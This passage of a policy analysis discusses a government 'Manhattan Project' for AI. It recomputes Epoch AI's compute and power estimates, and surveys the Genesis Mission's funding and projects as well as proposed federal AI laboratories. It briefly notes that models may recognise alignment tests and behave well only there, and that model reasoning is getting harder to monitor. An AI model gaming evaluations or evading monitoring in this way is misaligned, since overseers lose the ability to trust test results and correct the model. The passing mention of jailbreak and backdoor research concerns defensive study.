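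If the company responded to such a result by retraining the model until it passed, that wouldn't show that anyone understood what had gone wrong, even though the tests would have caught the problem before release. Checking the model's written reasoning may not explain the failure either, since Huxiu reports that part of this reasoning in OpenAI's Astra model has become harder to monitor.

Developers have no measure of alignment that works as well as loss does for prediction, so they can't estimate how much progress another $10 billion would buy. Tests of alignment are also less reliable than a computer's check of a proof, because a model that behaves well may have recognised the test. Even experts with unusual access can disagree about a model's capabilities. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic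 risk from its July models was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

The evidence from Levin and Maas's sixth sign, the behaviour of the companies, is now mixed. The companies raise and spend enormous sums, while their chief scientists discuss how to slow down. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, partly based on loss, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. Kaplan has doubts about using loss as the measure but wants to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) support a slowdown now because they consider alignment, security and society's readiness all inadequate. They admit that a limit on loss alone would let unused research pile up, which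 a thief could steal or a company could later use all at once.

A crash programme for AGI would therefore speed up the part of the work that is already going fast. Its director would also find it harder than a company would to hold back a model that failed its tests, because the director would have to explain to the president why the country was stopping in a race with China, while the company would lose a product launch.

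A crash programme aimed at AI safety instead of speed might work for the parts that are mostly engineering, such as protecting models from theft or building large test facilities. Much of the rest looks more like the early work at Los Alamos, where scientists had to find out what the problems were before anyone could assign a team to each one.

### Epoch AI's estimate, line by line

Compute is the input that a government could most obviously buy. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated that a national project could manage a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027. That is about 500 times the largest run known when they published in July 2025, and almost 10,000 times the run that produced GPT-4. They assumed that politicians would support and fund the project, and looked mostly at chips and power.

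The compute estimate starts with the budget. The Manhattan Project took 0.4% of GDP in its peak year, which would now be about $122 billion. For Apollo, the estimate uses 0.8%, or $244 billion, but that figure covers everything NASA did. Levin and Maas, relying on the Congressional Research Service, put Apollo at about 0.4% too.

Using the $244 billion, Berg and Ho's first calculation runs as follows.

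| Step | Figure used | Result so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly spending on hardware | 80% of $244 billion | $195 billion |
| Three years of spending, with chips 30% better value each year | × 3.99 | $779 billion at first-year prices |
| Arithmetic per dollar | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second | 1.7 × 10²² FLOP per second |
| Length of the run | 100 days | 1.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Share of the chips' maximum arithmetic that training achieves | 40% | 5.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
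| Doubling from less precise numbers (8 bits instead of 16) | × 2 | 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

Berg and Ho multiply correctly, but the result is about 5,700 times GPT-4's training compute, not the "about 10,000" they give at this point. Using the Manhattan Project's share of GDP, which is also the fairer figure for Apollo, halves the training run's compute to 5.9 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

The estimate also allows too much time for spending. Three years of spending from July 2025 would end in mid-2028, but a 100-day run that finished in December 2027 would have to start that September, with the chips already installed. Two years of spending at the Apollo rate would give about 6.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

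The second calculation counts the AI chips the country will have regardless of the government's budget. Berg and Ho valued the existing US stock of AI hardware at $99 billion and used the growth of Nvidia's sales to project purchases of about $230 billion a year. They converted this into the equivalent of 27 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that many developers used at the time, and estimated that running all of them for 100 days would yield about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

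That figure looks too high. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers. At the same 40% of that maximum, and with the same doubling as before, 27 million of them produce 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. To reach 3 × 10²⁹, the chips would have to run at about 64% of their maximum. The headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ is almost exactly what the second calculation should have given, but it does not follow from the first, which is based on government spending.

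### The power estimate is probably too low

Berg and Ho estimated that the 27 million chips would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW) of power, somewhat more than New York City's average use. They started from 10,200 watts for a server with eight H100s. At that rate, the chips would draw about 38 GW, including an extra 10% for cooling and other overheads. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, which roughly halves the total to 18.5 GW. They then multiplied this by 0.4 for "utilization".

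This seems to be the same 40% as in the compute calculation, and if so, it doesn't belong here. It measures how much of a chip's maximum arithmetic goes into training. A chip that reaches 40% of its maximum still draws a lot of power while it moves data, waits for memory and exchanges results with other chips. The servers wouldn't draw their full rated power all the time, so the true figure is probably below 18.5 GW. At 80% of the rating it would be about 15 GW, twice Berg and Ho's estimate.

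The difference affects their conclusion that power would not hold the project back. They noted that companies planned to install 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, enough for a 7.4 GW cluster but not for one twice that size. They also considered expanding a site already under construction and diverting electricity from nearby plants. To reach 7.4 GW, a project at Abilene would need roughly another 2% of Texas's generating capacity, and one at Homer City would need another 6% of Pennsylvania's. At 18.5 GW, the shares rise to about 10% and 29%.

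Splitting the run across several sites would make it easier to power, and Berg and Ho deliberately examined the hardest case, a single site. The government could also use the Defense Production Act to prioritize the project's orders for turbines and transformers. Power constraints probably wouldn't make the project impossible, but they could easily delay it by more time than it was supposed to save.

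### New money and pooled chips

In the first calculation the government buys chips, while in the second it takes control of chips that companies have bought or will buy, and spends nothing extra on them. The results are close because the companies' projected spending, $230 billion a year, is nearly what NASA's peak share of GDP would come to.

Much of the gain comes from pooling companies' chips. Epoch AI's earlier work considered training compute growing fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest training run would grow from about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest known in July 2025, to roughly 1.3 × 10²⁸ by the end of 2027. The headline estimate for a crash programme is about 16 times higher, which puts it two years ahead of the trend. Berg and Ho estimate that putting all the companies' chips under one organisation would give it four to five times as much compute as the largest single project,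 which accounts for about one of those two years.

The other year comes from using the chips differently. AI companies need most of their chips to serve customers and run experiments, but the second calculation assigns every chip in the country to a single run for 100 days. The estimate doesn't account for the disruption this would cause. Hospitals, banks and software firms that rely on AI would lose much of their service for over three months, and so would the researchers who use AI to improve AI.

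New government money would add less than its size suggests. If the government bought all the chips in the first calculation on top of all those in the second, total compute would rise by about 60%. On a trend of fourfold growth a year, that is about four months of growth. Even this assumes that manufacturers could nearly double their output without raising prices, and Berg and Ho say they left out price effects.

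### How much is left to buy in late 2026

The estimate assumes three years of spending before the end of 2027, but no national project began in 2025. A project that started now would have only one year. At the Apollo rate, and with the better chips of the estimate's third year, that year of spending would buy about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, provided that all the chips arrived before the run began.

The companies have kept spending. OpenAI's funding round alone raised about $120 billion, which is as large a share of today's GDP as the Manhattan Project took in its peak year. The comparison is inexact, because a funding round pays for several years and for much besides training. Still, Levin and Maas described a sprint as a project with ten to a hundred times the resources of existing ones, effectively beyond the means of private companies. Ten times OpenAI's round would be $1.2 trillion, or 4% of GDP.

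The largest current training runs are harder to compare with the estimate, because the leading companies mostly keep the figures secret. If the largest run has kept growing fourfold a year since July 2025, it would now be around 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Pooling would raise that to between 1.2 and 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, still far below Epoch's headline estimate.

A year's lead in compute also gives less than a year's lead in AI, because methods improve too. In small experiments, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found that better data made training 12 times as efficient between 2019 and 2025, and better model design made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain is about 44 times, or nearly a doubling every year. If frontier models improved at a similar rate, pooling would save eight to ten months instead of a year. At twice the earlier pace, which is METR's estimate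 for Anthropic, it would save four or five months. These figures are rough, but a given number of chips saves less time when the companies are progressing faster on their own.

Some of that would go on the merger itself. Developers usually do smaller runs before a very large one to check that their methods still work as the size increases, and they can't do all of these at once. Berg and Ho suggest this is partly why GPT-4.5 took longer and needed much more human effort than expected. Engineers from rival companies would also have to agree on one set of methods and make different kinds of chips work together.

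Pooling would also undermine the main strength of a crash programme, which is pursuing several methods at once. Groves did this, and AI companies now do something similar by competing. A state that put every chip into one enormous run would be betting on a single method, and OpenAI's two slow years of pretraining show that such a bet can go wrong.

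## The Genesis Mission: AI for science in the national laboratories

The US government invoked the Manhattan Project when it launched the Genesis Mission, but the programme leaves the race for AGI to companies. The Department of Energy has led the mission since November 2025, applying AI to scientific and military problems, including fusion power, childhood cancer and the design of weapon parts.

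### From FASST to an executive order

The department had proposed a more ambitious plan in July 2024, called Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology (FASST). The national laboratories would have prepared their scientific data for AI, built bigger computers, and trained and tested their own frontier-class models. Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski introduced a bill to authorise $2.4 billion a year for five years, but Congress did not pass it.

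The next administration used grander language but provided less money. Energy Secretary Chris Wright made his "Manhattan Project 2" remark in February 2025 at Oak Ridge, where the original project had enriched its uranium. That July, a large tax and spending law gave the department $150 million for AI models, a sixteenth of what FASST would have received in a single year. The laboratories were supposed to work with industry to clean up their data for AI and to start work on "self-improving" models for science and engineering.

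President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". A White House press release the same day, *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025), instead names the Apollo programme as the inspiration. Officials compared the mission's scale to both, according to McKenzie (2025), a reporter for the American Institute of Physics. The Department of Energy's stated aim was to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

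### What the platform is meant to do

Most of the order concerns a shared computer system called the American Science and Security Platform. It would combine the national laboratories' supercomputers, commercial cloud computing, federal datasets, AI models trained for particular sciences, and laboratories where robots run experiments. AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, would connect these parts.

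Suppose a chemist wants a strong magnet that contains no rare-earth metals. A model trained on decades of the laboratories' measurements would generate thousands of candidate compounds. An AI agent would simulate the more promising ones on a supercomputer and send the best few to a robotic laboratory, which would make and measure them. The measurements would go back into the model, which should make its next candidates better. The White House calls this a "closed-loop" platform. Each part of the loop already exists somewhere, but it will probably be hard to make 17 laboratories' data, machines and security rules work together.

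The order gave the secretary 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, 90 days to identify the available computers and 120 days to choose the first datasets and models. Within 270 days, by 21 August 2026, the department had to try to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge. Karthik Duraisamy, an engineer at the University of Michigan, attended a summit for universities about a third of the way through that period. In *Some insights from the Genesis Mission University Summit 02/18* (Duraisamy, 2026), he noted that the summit had included little discussion of the platform and that the platform needed its own workshop.

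The order requires outside partners to meet common cybersecurity standards and pass vetting before they can use the platform, and to follow the laws on classified information, privacy and exports. Companies can also contribute proprietary data, which the platform must protect.

The order leaves almost all intellectual property questions to the secretary, who must write "clear policies" on ownership, licensing, trade secrets and commercialisation, including for inventions that come out of experiments directed by AI. It doesn't determine whether the chemist's magnet would belong to the laboratory, her university or the company whose model suggested it. Groves had settled the question of ownership in the government's favour.

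### The projects so far

In December 2025 the department announced the first Genesis Mission awards, $320 million for AI projects, largely at its own laboratories (Zhang 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). The total included $30 million for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago.

An open competition followed and drew more than 5,000 applications. In July 2026, the department chose 278 of them, less than 6%. The figures below come from the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026).

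| Type of institution | Projects it leads | Share of projects | Institutions taking part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Universities | 168 | 60% | 142 |
| National laboratories | 87 | 31% | 16 |
| Companies | 19 | 7% | 157 |
| Nonprofits | 4 | 1% | 13 |
| Other | 0 | 0% | 14 |

Companies are the largest group of participants but lead few of the projects. Universities lead most of them, which is a little surprising because the White House presented the programme as a mobilisation of the national laboratories. The weapons laboratories are not especially prominent either. *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026) reports that the two laboratories together lead 13 projects.

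Most of the projects are small. The largest award, for the use of AI in nuclear energy, is worth $60 million over three years. It is probably for Prometheus, a project led by Idaho National Laboratory. Penn State, one of the partners, describes Prometheus as the mission's first "Phase II" award. The $60 million is about a fifth of the money for all 278 projects, according to *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026), the American Institute of Physics' policy newsletter. The other 277 would therefore average between $700,000 and $900,000 each. This is about twice the yearly cost of a typical project that the laboratories choose for themselves, and far less than the cost of a Manhattan Project plant.

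In October the department added six more small projects and 12 larger ones, with the larger ones worth $159 million in total, or about $13 million each. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) puts the first year's total at 297 projects. Subjects of the 12 larger projects include RNA structures, geothermal reservoirs, rare-earth extraction and particle accelerators. By then the department was using "Super Intelligence" for the same kind of work it had called AI in July. None of these projects aims at superintelligence in the usual sense. Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, also reported $96 million for early-career researchers and a new fellowship for graduate students.

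Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, runs the mission. In December 2026 he said that AI agents were already in use across the national laboratories and that the department wanted to connect them in a broader network (Dille, 2026, *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research*). He has also called his aim an "Internet of Science".

Most of this work is too new to have produced scientific results, since the July teams have had less than five months. The most concrete gain made public so far is at Argonne, where a project with Nvidia cut the time for a round of materials simulations, data collection and reporting from weeks to days, according to Ian Buck, an Nvidia vice president quoted in EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (2026). Nvidia sells the chips, so it has an interest in reporting gains. The gain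 is also in speed, and the scientists could be getting ordinary results faster.

### How much of the $5 billion is new

The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) reports "more than $5 billion in Federal commitments", the figure that made headlines in July. The announcement covers more than 15 agencies and doesn't break down the total, but some of the agencies gave their own figures.

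| Agency | Amount | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Energy | Over $250 million | The department's budget, for the July awards |
| Defense | Over $200 million | Fiscal year 2026 funds |
| Defense | Over $1.3 billion | Fiscal year 2027 funds |
| NASA | Over $100 million | The administrator's estimate for "the next few years" |
| Interior | About $110 million | Fiscal years 2025 and 2026 |

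These add up to roughly $2 billion, so if they all belong to the $5 billion, another $3 billion has no public explanation.

Very little of the $2 billion looks new. The Department of the Interior's figure, from its *Interior Highlights Scientific Leadership Supporting the Genesis Mission*, includes money from a fiscal year that ended almost two months before Trump signed the order. The department must have spent that money on something else, or on the same work under another name. The largest item, the Pentagon's $1.3 billion, depended on a 2027 budget that Congress had not passed when officials announced the figure.

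Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee that the $5 billion for Genesis would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, and that total federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). If the total falls while Genesis gets $5 billion, other research must lose money, unless the agencies have relabelled work they were already doing.

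Gil disagrees, at least about his own department. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), he rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission. He may be right that nobody cancelled a physics grant to pay for an AI one, but the department's 2027 budget request would cut the combined funding of the 14 laboratories outside the weapons programme by 13%. These include the ten Office of Science laboratories, which do mostly open research and which the mission relies on for much of its data and many of its scientists.

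The clearest case of new public money is therefore the $150 million that Congress approved before the mission existed. Some of the rest may also be new, but nobody has published the accounts that would show it.

Companies have also pledged money, or support to which they assign a dollar value. In July, AIP reported pledges of more than $800 million from the mission's partners, including $40 million in AI use and cloud credits from Google. By December, according to Nvidia, 70 partners had committed $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other support. Nvidia's own pledge is $1 billion in computing, staff and expertise over five years. Credits for unused computing time may cost a company much less than their list price, and they also get scientists used to its products, but the laboratories can still do useful work with them.

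### Who supplies the models

OpenAI was the first big supplier. In January 2025 it agreed to let the national laboratories run one of its reasoning models on Venado, an Nvidia-based supercomputer at Los Alamos that scientists from Livermore and Sandia would also use. For nuclear security work, OpenAI promised that its researchers with security clearances would review uses and advise on safety.

Unlike an ordinary chatbot subscription, this arrangement lets the laboratory run the model on its own machine, so weapons data doesn't have to leave the building. But the laboratory doesn't get the training data or the methods that produced the model, so its scientists can use and test it but couldn't make the next one.

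The number of suppliers grew in December 2025, when the White House named more than two dozen companies as participants, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Invezz (2025) reported that some had signed agreements, some already had projects with the department, and others had only expressed interest.

Gil now wants to depend less on the companies' closed models. He estimates that, to keep costs down, open models will have to supply about 75% of the tokens (the small units of text or data that a model processes) that the laboratories' 40,000 scientists and engineers use. Open models can keep costs down because several hosting companies can compete to run the same one. Agents make the need to control costs more pressing, because an agent that works all night uses far more tokens than a scientist who asks a few questions.

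He also said that the laboratories would adapt existing models with their own data and expertise and would not try to build leading models. FASST had proposed the opposite two years earlier. Adapting existing models is a sensible choice for a programme with this budget, but it makes the pace of the mission depend on what others decide to release.

Many of the best open models come from China, and a weapons laboratory could hardly adopt one without opposition in Congress. The department plans an open model with Arcee AI, a small American developer, which would give the laboratories a domestic option. Arcee has far less money and computing power than the leading companies, so its model would have to be good enough at science to make up for being weaker in general. That seems possible in fields where the laboratories hold data that nobody else has.

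### Who supplies the machines

The laboratories have bought supercomputers from companies for decades, and Genesis continues this on a larger scale. Nvidia is working with the department on two AI machines at Argonne. Equinox will have 10,000 chips and Solstice 100,000, according to daily.dev's summary of a talk by Wright and Buck. AMD is supplying two more, Lux and Discovery, at Oak Ridge. A Dell machine called Doudna is due by the end of 2026, the Potomac Officers Club reports.

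Solstice is by far the largest of these. For comparison, Venado has about 2,500 AI chips, and El Capitan, Livermore's weapons supercomputer, has about 44,500. But xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis already had more than 200,000 in 2025.

Solstice's advertised speed is 5,000 exaflops (an exaflop is 10¹⁸ operations a second), or 5 × 10¹⁶ operations a second for each chip. Nvidia claims that speed for calculations with very imprecise 4-bit numbers. Developers mostly train models with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, which the chips process much more slowly.

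As a rough estimate, suppose each Solstice chip does ten times as much training arithmetic as an H100, which is probably a little generous. The machine would then equal a million H100s, less than 4% of the 27 million that Berg and Ho expected the country to have by the end of 2027. If it spent 100 days on a single training run at 40% of its maximum speed, it would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP with 16-bit numbers, or twice that with 8-bit numbers. The largest run today may be around 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

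So the government could train something close to a current frontier model on a machine it already plans to have, if it also had the people, methods and data. However, thousands of scientists would lose the machine for more than three months to produce one model, which the companies would probably have overtaken by the time it was finished. The companies also need several times as much computing for experiments as for the final training run. The department is building Solstice to share among many users, and 100,000 chips is a large number for that purpose.

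### One project in detail: the SPARC digital twin

Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company in Massachusetts, is building a fusion reactor called SPARC, which will use strong magnets to hold a cloud of hydrogen hot enough for the atoms to fuse. By 2028, the company wants the fusion to release more energy than the operators put into heating the fuel, a milestone called energy gain. One of the October awards pays the company and its partners, including MIT and Nvidia, to build a "digital twin" of SPARC, a computer replica that behaves like the real reactor.

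The hot gas, or plasma, is turbulent and can escape or damage the walls. Physicists can simulate it, but a detailed simulation may take days on a supercomputer, which is too long to help choose the settings for the next experiment. Builders of such replicas normally run many detailed simulations in advance and train an AI model to imitate them. The model is less exact but takes seconds. Operators can then try changes in the heating or the magnet current on the replica, reject settings that look dangerous, and run the best one on the reactor. Afterwards they compare the measurements with the prediction and correct the model.

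This suits AI well because the aim is clear, the team can simulate as much training data as its resources allow, and it will be able to check its predictions against every run of the reactor. Buck said that early work on fusion had shown how developers could adapt an open model to a specialised field.

The replica has not yet guided an experiment, because SPARC is not running. Gil hopes the replica will help the reactor achieve energy gain within weeks or months of starting up. He pointed out that the only previous fusion energy gain, at Livermore, came nearly 20 years after the effort there began.

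The comparison makes the replica look more useful than it should, because Livermore fires lasers at a tiny pellet of fuel while SPARC uses magnets, and the two methods have different problems. SPARC also benefits from decades of experiments on other magnetic reactors. If it succeeds within months, it will be hard to tell how much the AI contributed. A fairer test would be whether the replica's predictions were more accurate than those of the physicists' older methods on the same runs, and whether the operators needed fewer runs as a result.

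The government pays for part of the project's software, while a private company owns the reactor and leads the research. In 1943, by contrast, the government owned the Manhattan Project's reactors. If fusion works, the country gets a new source of power and the company gets a valuable head start, a kind of bargain the government often makes with industry.

### Testing the comparison with the Manhattan Project

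Officials have compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project. One difference is the goal. The Manhattan Project had one product, the bomb, while the White House's July list contains 18 challenges, ranging from veterans' health to tracing debris from a nuclear explosion. The three that involve nuclear weapons or nuclear forensics most closely resemble the Manhattan Project. Nearly every team in the 278 projects is trying to produce something different, whereas the Manhattan Project's uranium plants used different methods to reach the same result.

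The mission has one overall aim, to double scientific productivity, but nobody has said how to measure it. In November 2025 the department wrote of doubling "productivity and impact", but in July the White House promised to double "R&D output" instead. A country that spent twice as much and published twice as many papers would double its output without becoming more productive. AI also makes it very easy to write papers. Duraisamy reported a worry among researchers at the February summit that the mission might double output while destroying the conditions behind "the 1% of work that actually matters".

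Gil's supporters could reply that science has always had many goals and that the platform is the common product. This is a reasonable defence of the mission, but it means dropping the comparison with the bomb.

Another difference is who knows how to do the work. The physicists worked for the government during the war, but now companies hold the central knowledge of how to make a frontier model, and the government is their customer. The strongest reply is that the mission doesn't need that knowledge, because AI is an instrument that its scientists can use without controlling the companies that make it. Those scientists know how plasmas, proteins and plutonium behave, and they hold data about them that no company has.

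I think the reply holds as long as the supplier is willing to keep providing the instrument and the instrument keeps working well. A telescope still works after its maker goes out of business, and so does an open model on the laboratory's own computer. A company that hosts a closed model can change it, raise its price or withdraw it. Gil's preference for open models therefore protects the laboratories' access to working models as well as their budget.

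The mission's funding is also much smaller than the Manhattan Project's. The full $5 billion, which covers several years, is 4% of what the Manhattan Project's peak-year share of GDP would come to today, and roughly what Los Alamos alone spends in one year.

Legal authority may be the most serious weakness. A president can order the department to build a platform but can't give it money that Congress hasn't appropriated. In seven places, the order therefore makes the work subject to appropriations. Groves had a wartime president's discretionary funds and then open-ended funding from congressional leaders, and nobody has offered Gil either.

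Critics add that the administration is cutting some of what the mission needs. *White House Orders AI for Science*, a newsletter article that draws on reporting by Politico, lists cuts to weather data, a pause in health data collection and the closure of several facilities that collected or maintained government data. A model can learn from old records for a while, but it needs new data to learn about a new disease or a changing climate. At the July hearing, members of Congress asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in delayed National Science Foundation grants, and he said he wasn't aware of the details.

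Gil largely agrees with the critics about funding. In Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026), he said that the mission would last only if Congress appropriated more for research and passed a bipartisan law to establish it. He was talking to members of both parties about such a law. Wright makes a broader case. In NVIDIA's *Powering the Next American Century*, he and Buck argue that American leadership in AI depends on energy, and that AI will help build the energy supply it needs. If the fusion and nuclear projects succeed, a few hundred million dollars will have been a low price for them.

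### A laboratory programme without a laboratory's foundations

In most respects Genesis looks like the work of the national laboratories after 1945. Like the Stanford accelerator, it offers outside scientists a shared machine that no university could afford. It has a ten-year aim, covers many subjects, and lets small teams explore before the department pays for bigger projects. Kratsios said that America's great scientific achievements came from national mobilisations "paired with the construction of new institutions", but so far the mission has mostly used existing ones.

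The Genesis Mission lacks the protections that made the national laboratories last. A laboratory has a sponsoring agreement, a contract of up to five years and its own line in the budget, while the next president could quickly revoke the Genesis order. The mission also has little outside oversight. The order requires an annual report on the platform's condition, users and measurable scientific advances, but that report goes to the president. Congress can still ask questions when it votes on funding, and the laboratories remain under their usual supervision.

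Scientific independence is another concern. The department says it chose the July projects by merit review. But the White House budget office has proposed a rule that would let political appointees, rather than the scientists who review proposals, decide which research gets federal grants. Kratsios defends the rule as a way to fund bolder ideas, while thousands of scientists have objected to it. If it applies to later rounds of Genesis, the mission could move further from the laboratory model, in which the sponsor sets the aims and the scientists choose the methods.

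Los Alamos could let its scientists talk freely because they all worked behind the same fence. Genesis has 342 institutions in its first round alone, and the same platform is meant to serve students, companies with trade secrets, hospitals with patient records and people who design nuclear weapons. It will need many compartments, each with its own access rules, which is the arrangement Oppenheimer fought against. As the department separates users more strictly, they will gain less from sharing a platform.

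## Proposals for a government AI laboratory

The Genesis Mission treats AI as a tool for other sciences. Other proposals would give the government a laboratory that studies AI itself. They differ on whether the laboratory should train its own frontier models or examine models that companies have trained.

### The National AI Laboratory

The most detailed plan comes from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group founded by Manhattan Project veterans in 1945. It wants the Commerce Department to sponsor a new federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) called the National AI Laboratory (NAIL). Commerce has already been assigned much of the work the laboratory would do. Nearly two-fifths of the recommendations in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 involve the department, which is supposed to evaluate models, develop standards, promote exports of American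 AI and keep sensitive technology from adversaries.

NAIL would do the research behind those duties. For example, a hospital can't judge from a commercial model's medical exam score how often an assistant built on it will give real patients harmful advice. NAIL's researchers would look for tests that predict this, and Commerce could base standards on them. The researchers would also look for weaknesses such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and backdoors (hidden triggers that change its behaviour). They would quickly examine important new foreign models and advise on which models and chips need export controls.

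NAIL would not train frontier models, though it could train small ones. Training a frontier model from scratch can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas experiments on existing models need only millions of dollars' worth of computing a year. Relying on existing models is sensible for measuring how models behave, but less so for finding out why they behave that way, because the answer may lie in training data and methods that the companies keep secret.

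The main argument for a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is that the contractor running it would not have to follow the federal hiring and pay rules that apply to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office. The Federation of American Scientists proposes keeping CAISI to oversee NAIL and adding a charitable foundation to raise private money.

To found an FFRDC, Commerce must show that no existing body can meet the need. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University has AI experts, but it works for the Pentagon. Commerce's only current FFRDC, run by the nonprofit MITRE, deals with cybersecurity. Universities and nonprofits also study models, but they don't cover the full range of questions Commerce has to answer.

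Sponsorship by Commerce creates a conflict of interest that the proposal doesn't resolve. Commerce wants foreign customers to trust and buy American AI, and its own laboratory would judge whether that AI deserves their trust. NAIL could publish its results and its contractor could be independent, but Commerce would still set the laboratory's objectives and decide whether to renew the contract.

### Two sizes and a slow start

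The proposal describes a prototype and a full laboratory. The prototype would have a few dozen researchers and support staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The full laboratory would be comparable to the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million, only about 2.5% of the budget of Los Alamos.

Either one would take a while to set up. Commerce would have to publish at least three notices over 90 days and ask for comments, get the plan through a White House procurement office, choose an operator, write a sponsoring agreement and persuade Congress to keep funding it. The contract for MITRE's cybersecurity centre came in September 2014, 17 months after the first notice. The Department of Homeland Security took 12 to 18 months to set up a systems engineering centre after announcing it in 2008. Los Alamos, by contrast, opened about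 seven months after Groves took charge of the bomb project.

If Commerce published its first notice now, the 18 months would end in mid-2028. AI is changing so fast that any list of tests in the founding documents would be badly out of date by then, but the basic problem of predicting a model's behaviour from tests will probably remain. An 18-month wait is therefore tolerable for NAIL's long-term research but much too long for its other job, responding rapidly to new models.

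The prototype wouldn't help much with this, since a small centre has to go through the same legal steps as a large one. A quicker option is to lend people to CAISI. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026) points out that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow staff from universities and existing FFRDCs and share the cost. Borrowed staff could do the urgent testing while Commerce went through the founding process.

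So far NAIL is only a proposal.

### A larger testing office

The Federation of American Scientists also published a plan for a bigger CAISI, which it calls CAISI+. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an office with 80 to 150 technical staff, which would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up.

CAISI+ would stay inside the government and have a role in emergencies. Its director would be the president's principal adviser on AI risks and could put warnings in the President's Daily Brief (the daily intelligence summary) and call urgent meetings of senior security officials. A contractor could hardly have that authority, which is the best reason to prefer a government office to an FFRDC for this part of the work.

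Much of the plan concerns a secure computer. Some tests require a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. CAISI+ would keep them in a facility with no connection to outside networks, built to withstand attacks by hostile states. The computer would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, whereas Meta used 16,000 to train its Llama 3.1 model in 2024. The hard part is security, because neither AI companies nor existing data centres can reliably keep out a determined state, according to the consultancy Gladstone AI, cited by the Federation of American Scientists. Without such a facility, CAISI+ could not safely hold companies' weights and would lose many of its most useful tests.

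The schedule called for full capacity by early 2027. That now looks impossible, since Congress gave CAISI no more than $10 million for fiscal year 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House science committee voted unanimously in June 2026 for a bill to write CAISI into law, with $20 million a year until 2032. That amount is less than a third of the lowest estimate for CAISI+. The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called it "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the office needed. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the office could hire.

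### Hammond's Manhattan Project for AI safety

The idea of a government laboratory that does train frontier models predates most of these plans. In May 2023 the economist Samuel Hammond proposed one in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety*. His proposal combined elements of both models. It had the Manhattan Project's urgency, heavy spending and power to make companies take part. The work was closer to that of a national laboratory, with shared machines on which outside scientists could study how large AI models work.

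Hammond gave the project five functions:

1. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety rules.
2. The government would build highly secure data centres, cut off from outside networks, with the companies' help.
3. Companies would have to cooperate on safety research, and to train and test risky models in those data centres.
4. Academics could examine the insides of large models.
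5. Agencies could train models on their own sensitive data.

He would have sorted research by risk, much as biologists do with dangerous germs. Companies could freely continue low-risk work, which included nearly all existing products. For models somewhat stronger than GPT-4, they would have to accept outside audits and keep the weights private. The largest training runs could take place only in government data centres.

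Hammond's most unusual proposal was for the government to build models "far more powerful than what is currently economical" for companies, including some that might be dangerous. Officials would then see what such models could do years before they reached the market. Researchers could also deliberately train models to misbehave so they could study the misbehaviour. He accepted that this work might create a superintelligence, but thought it better to find that out under controlled conditions.

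The economics have changed since Hammond made his proposal. He estimated that GPT-4 cost no more than $200 million to train and that the Manhattan Project cost $24 billion in today's money, so the government could easily have outspent the companies. In 2026 OpenAI raised about five times the Manhattan Project's cost in one funding round. A government project with "several billion dollars", as Hammond suggested, would no longer provide an early view of future AI capabilities. The other functions he proposed remain more relevant, especially secure data centres and access to the models for outsiders. The government has never set up the project, and its testing of company models still relies largely on the companies' cooperation.

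### Public AI and a reply from industry

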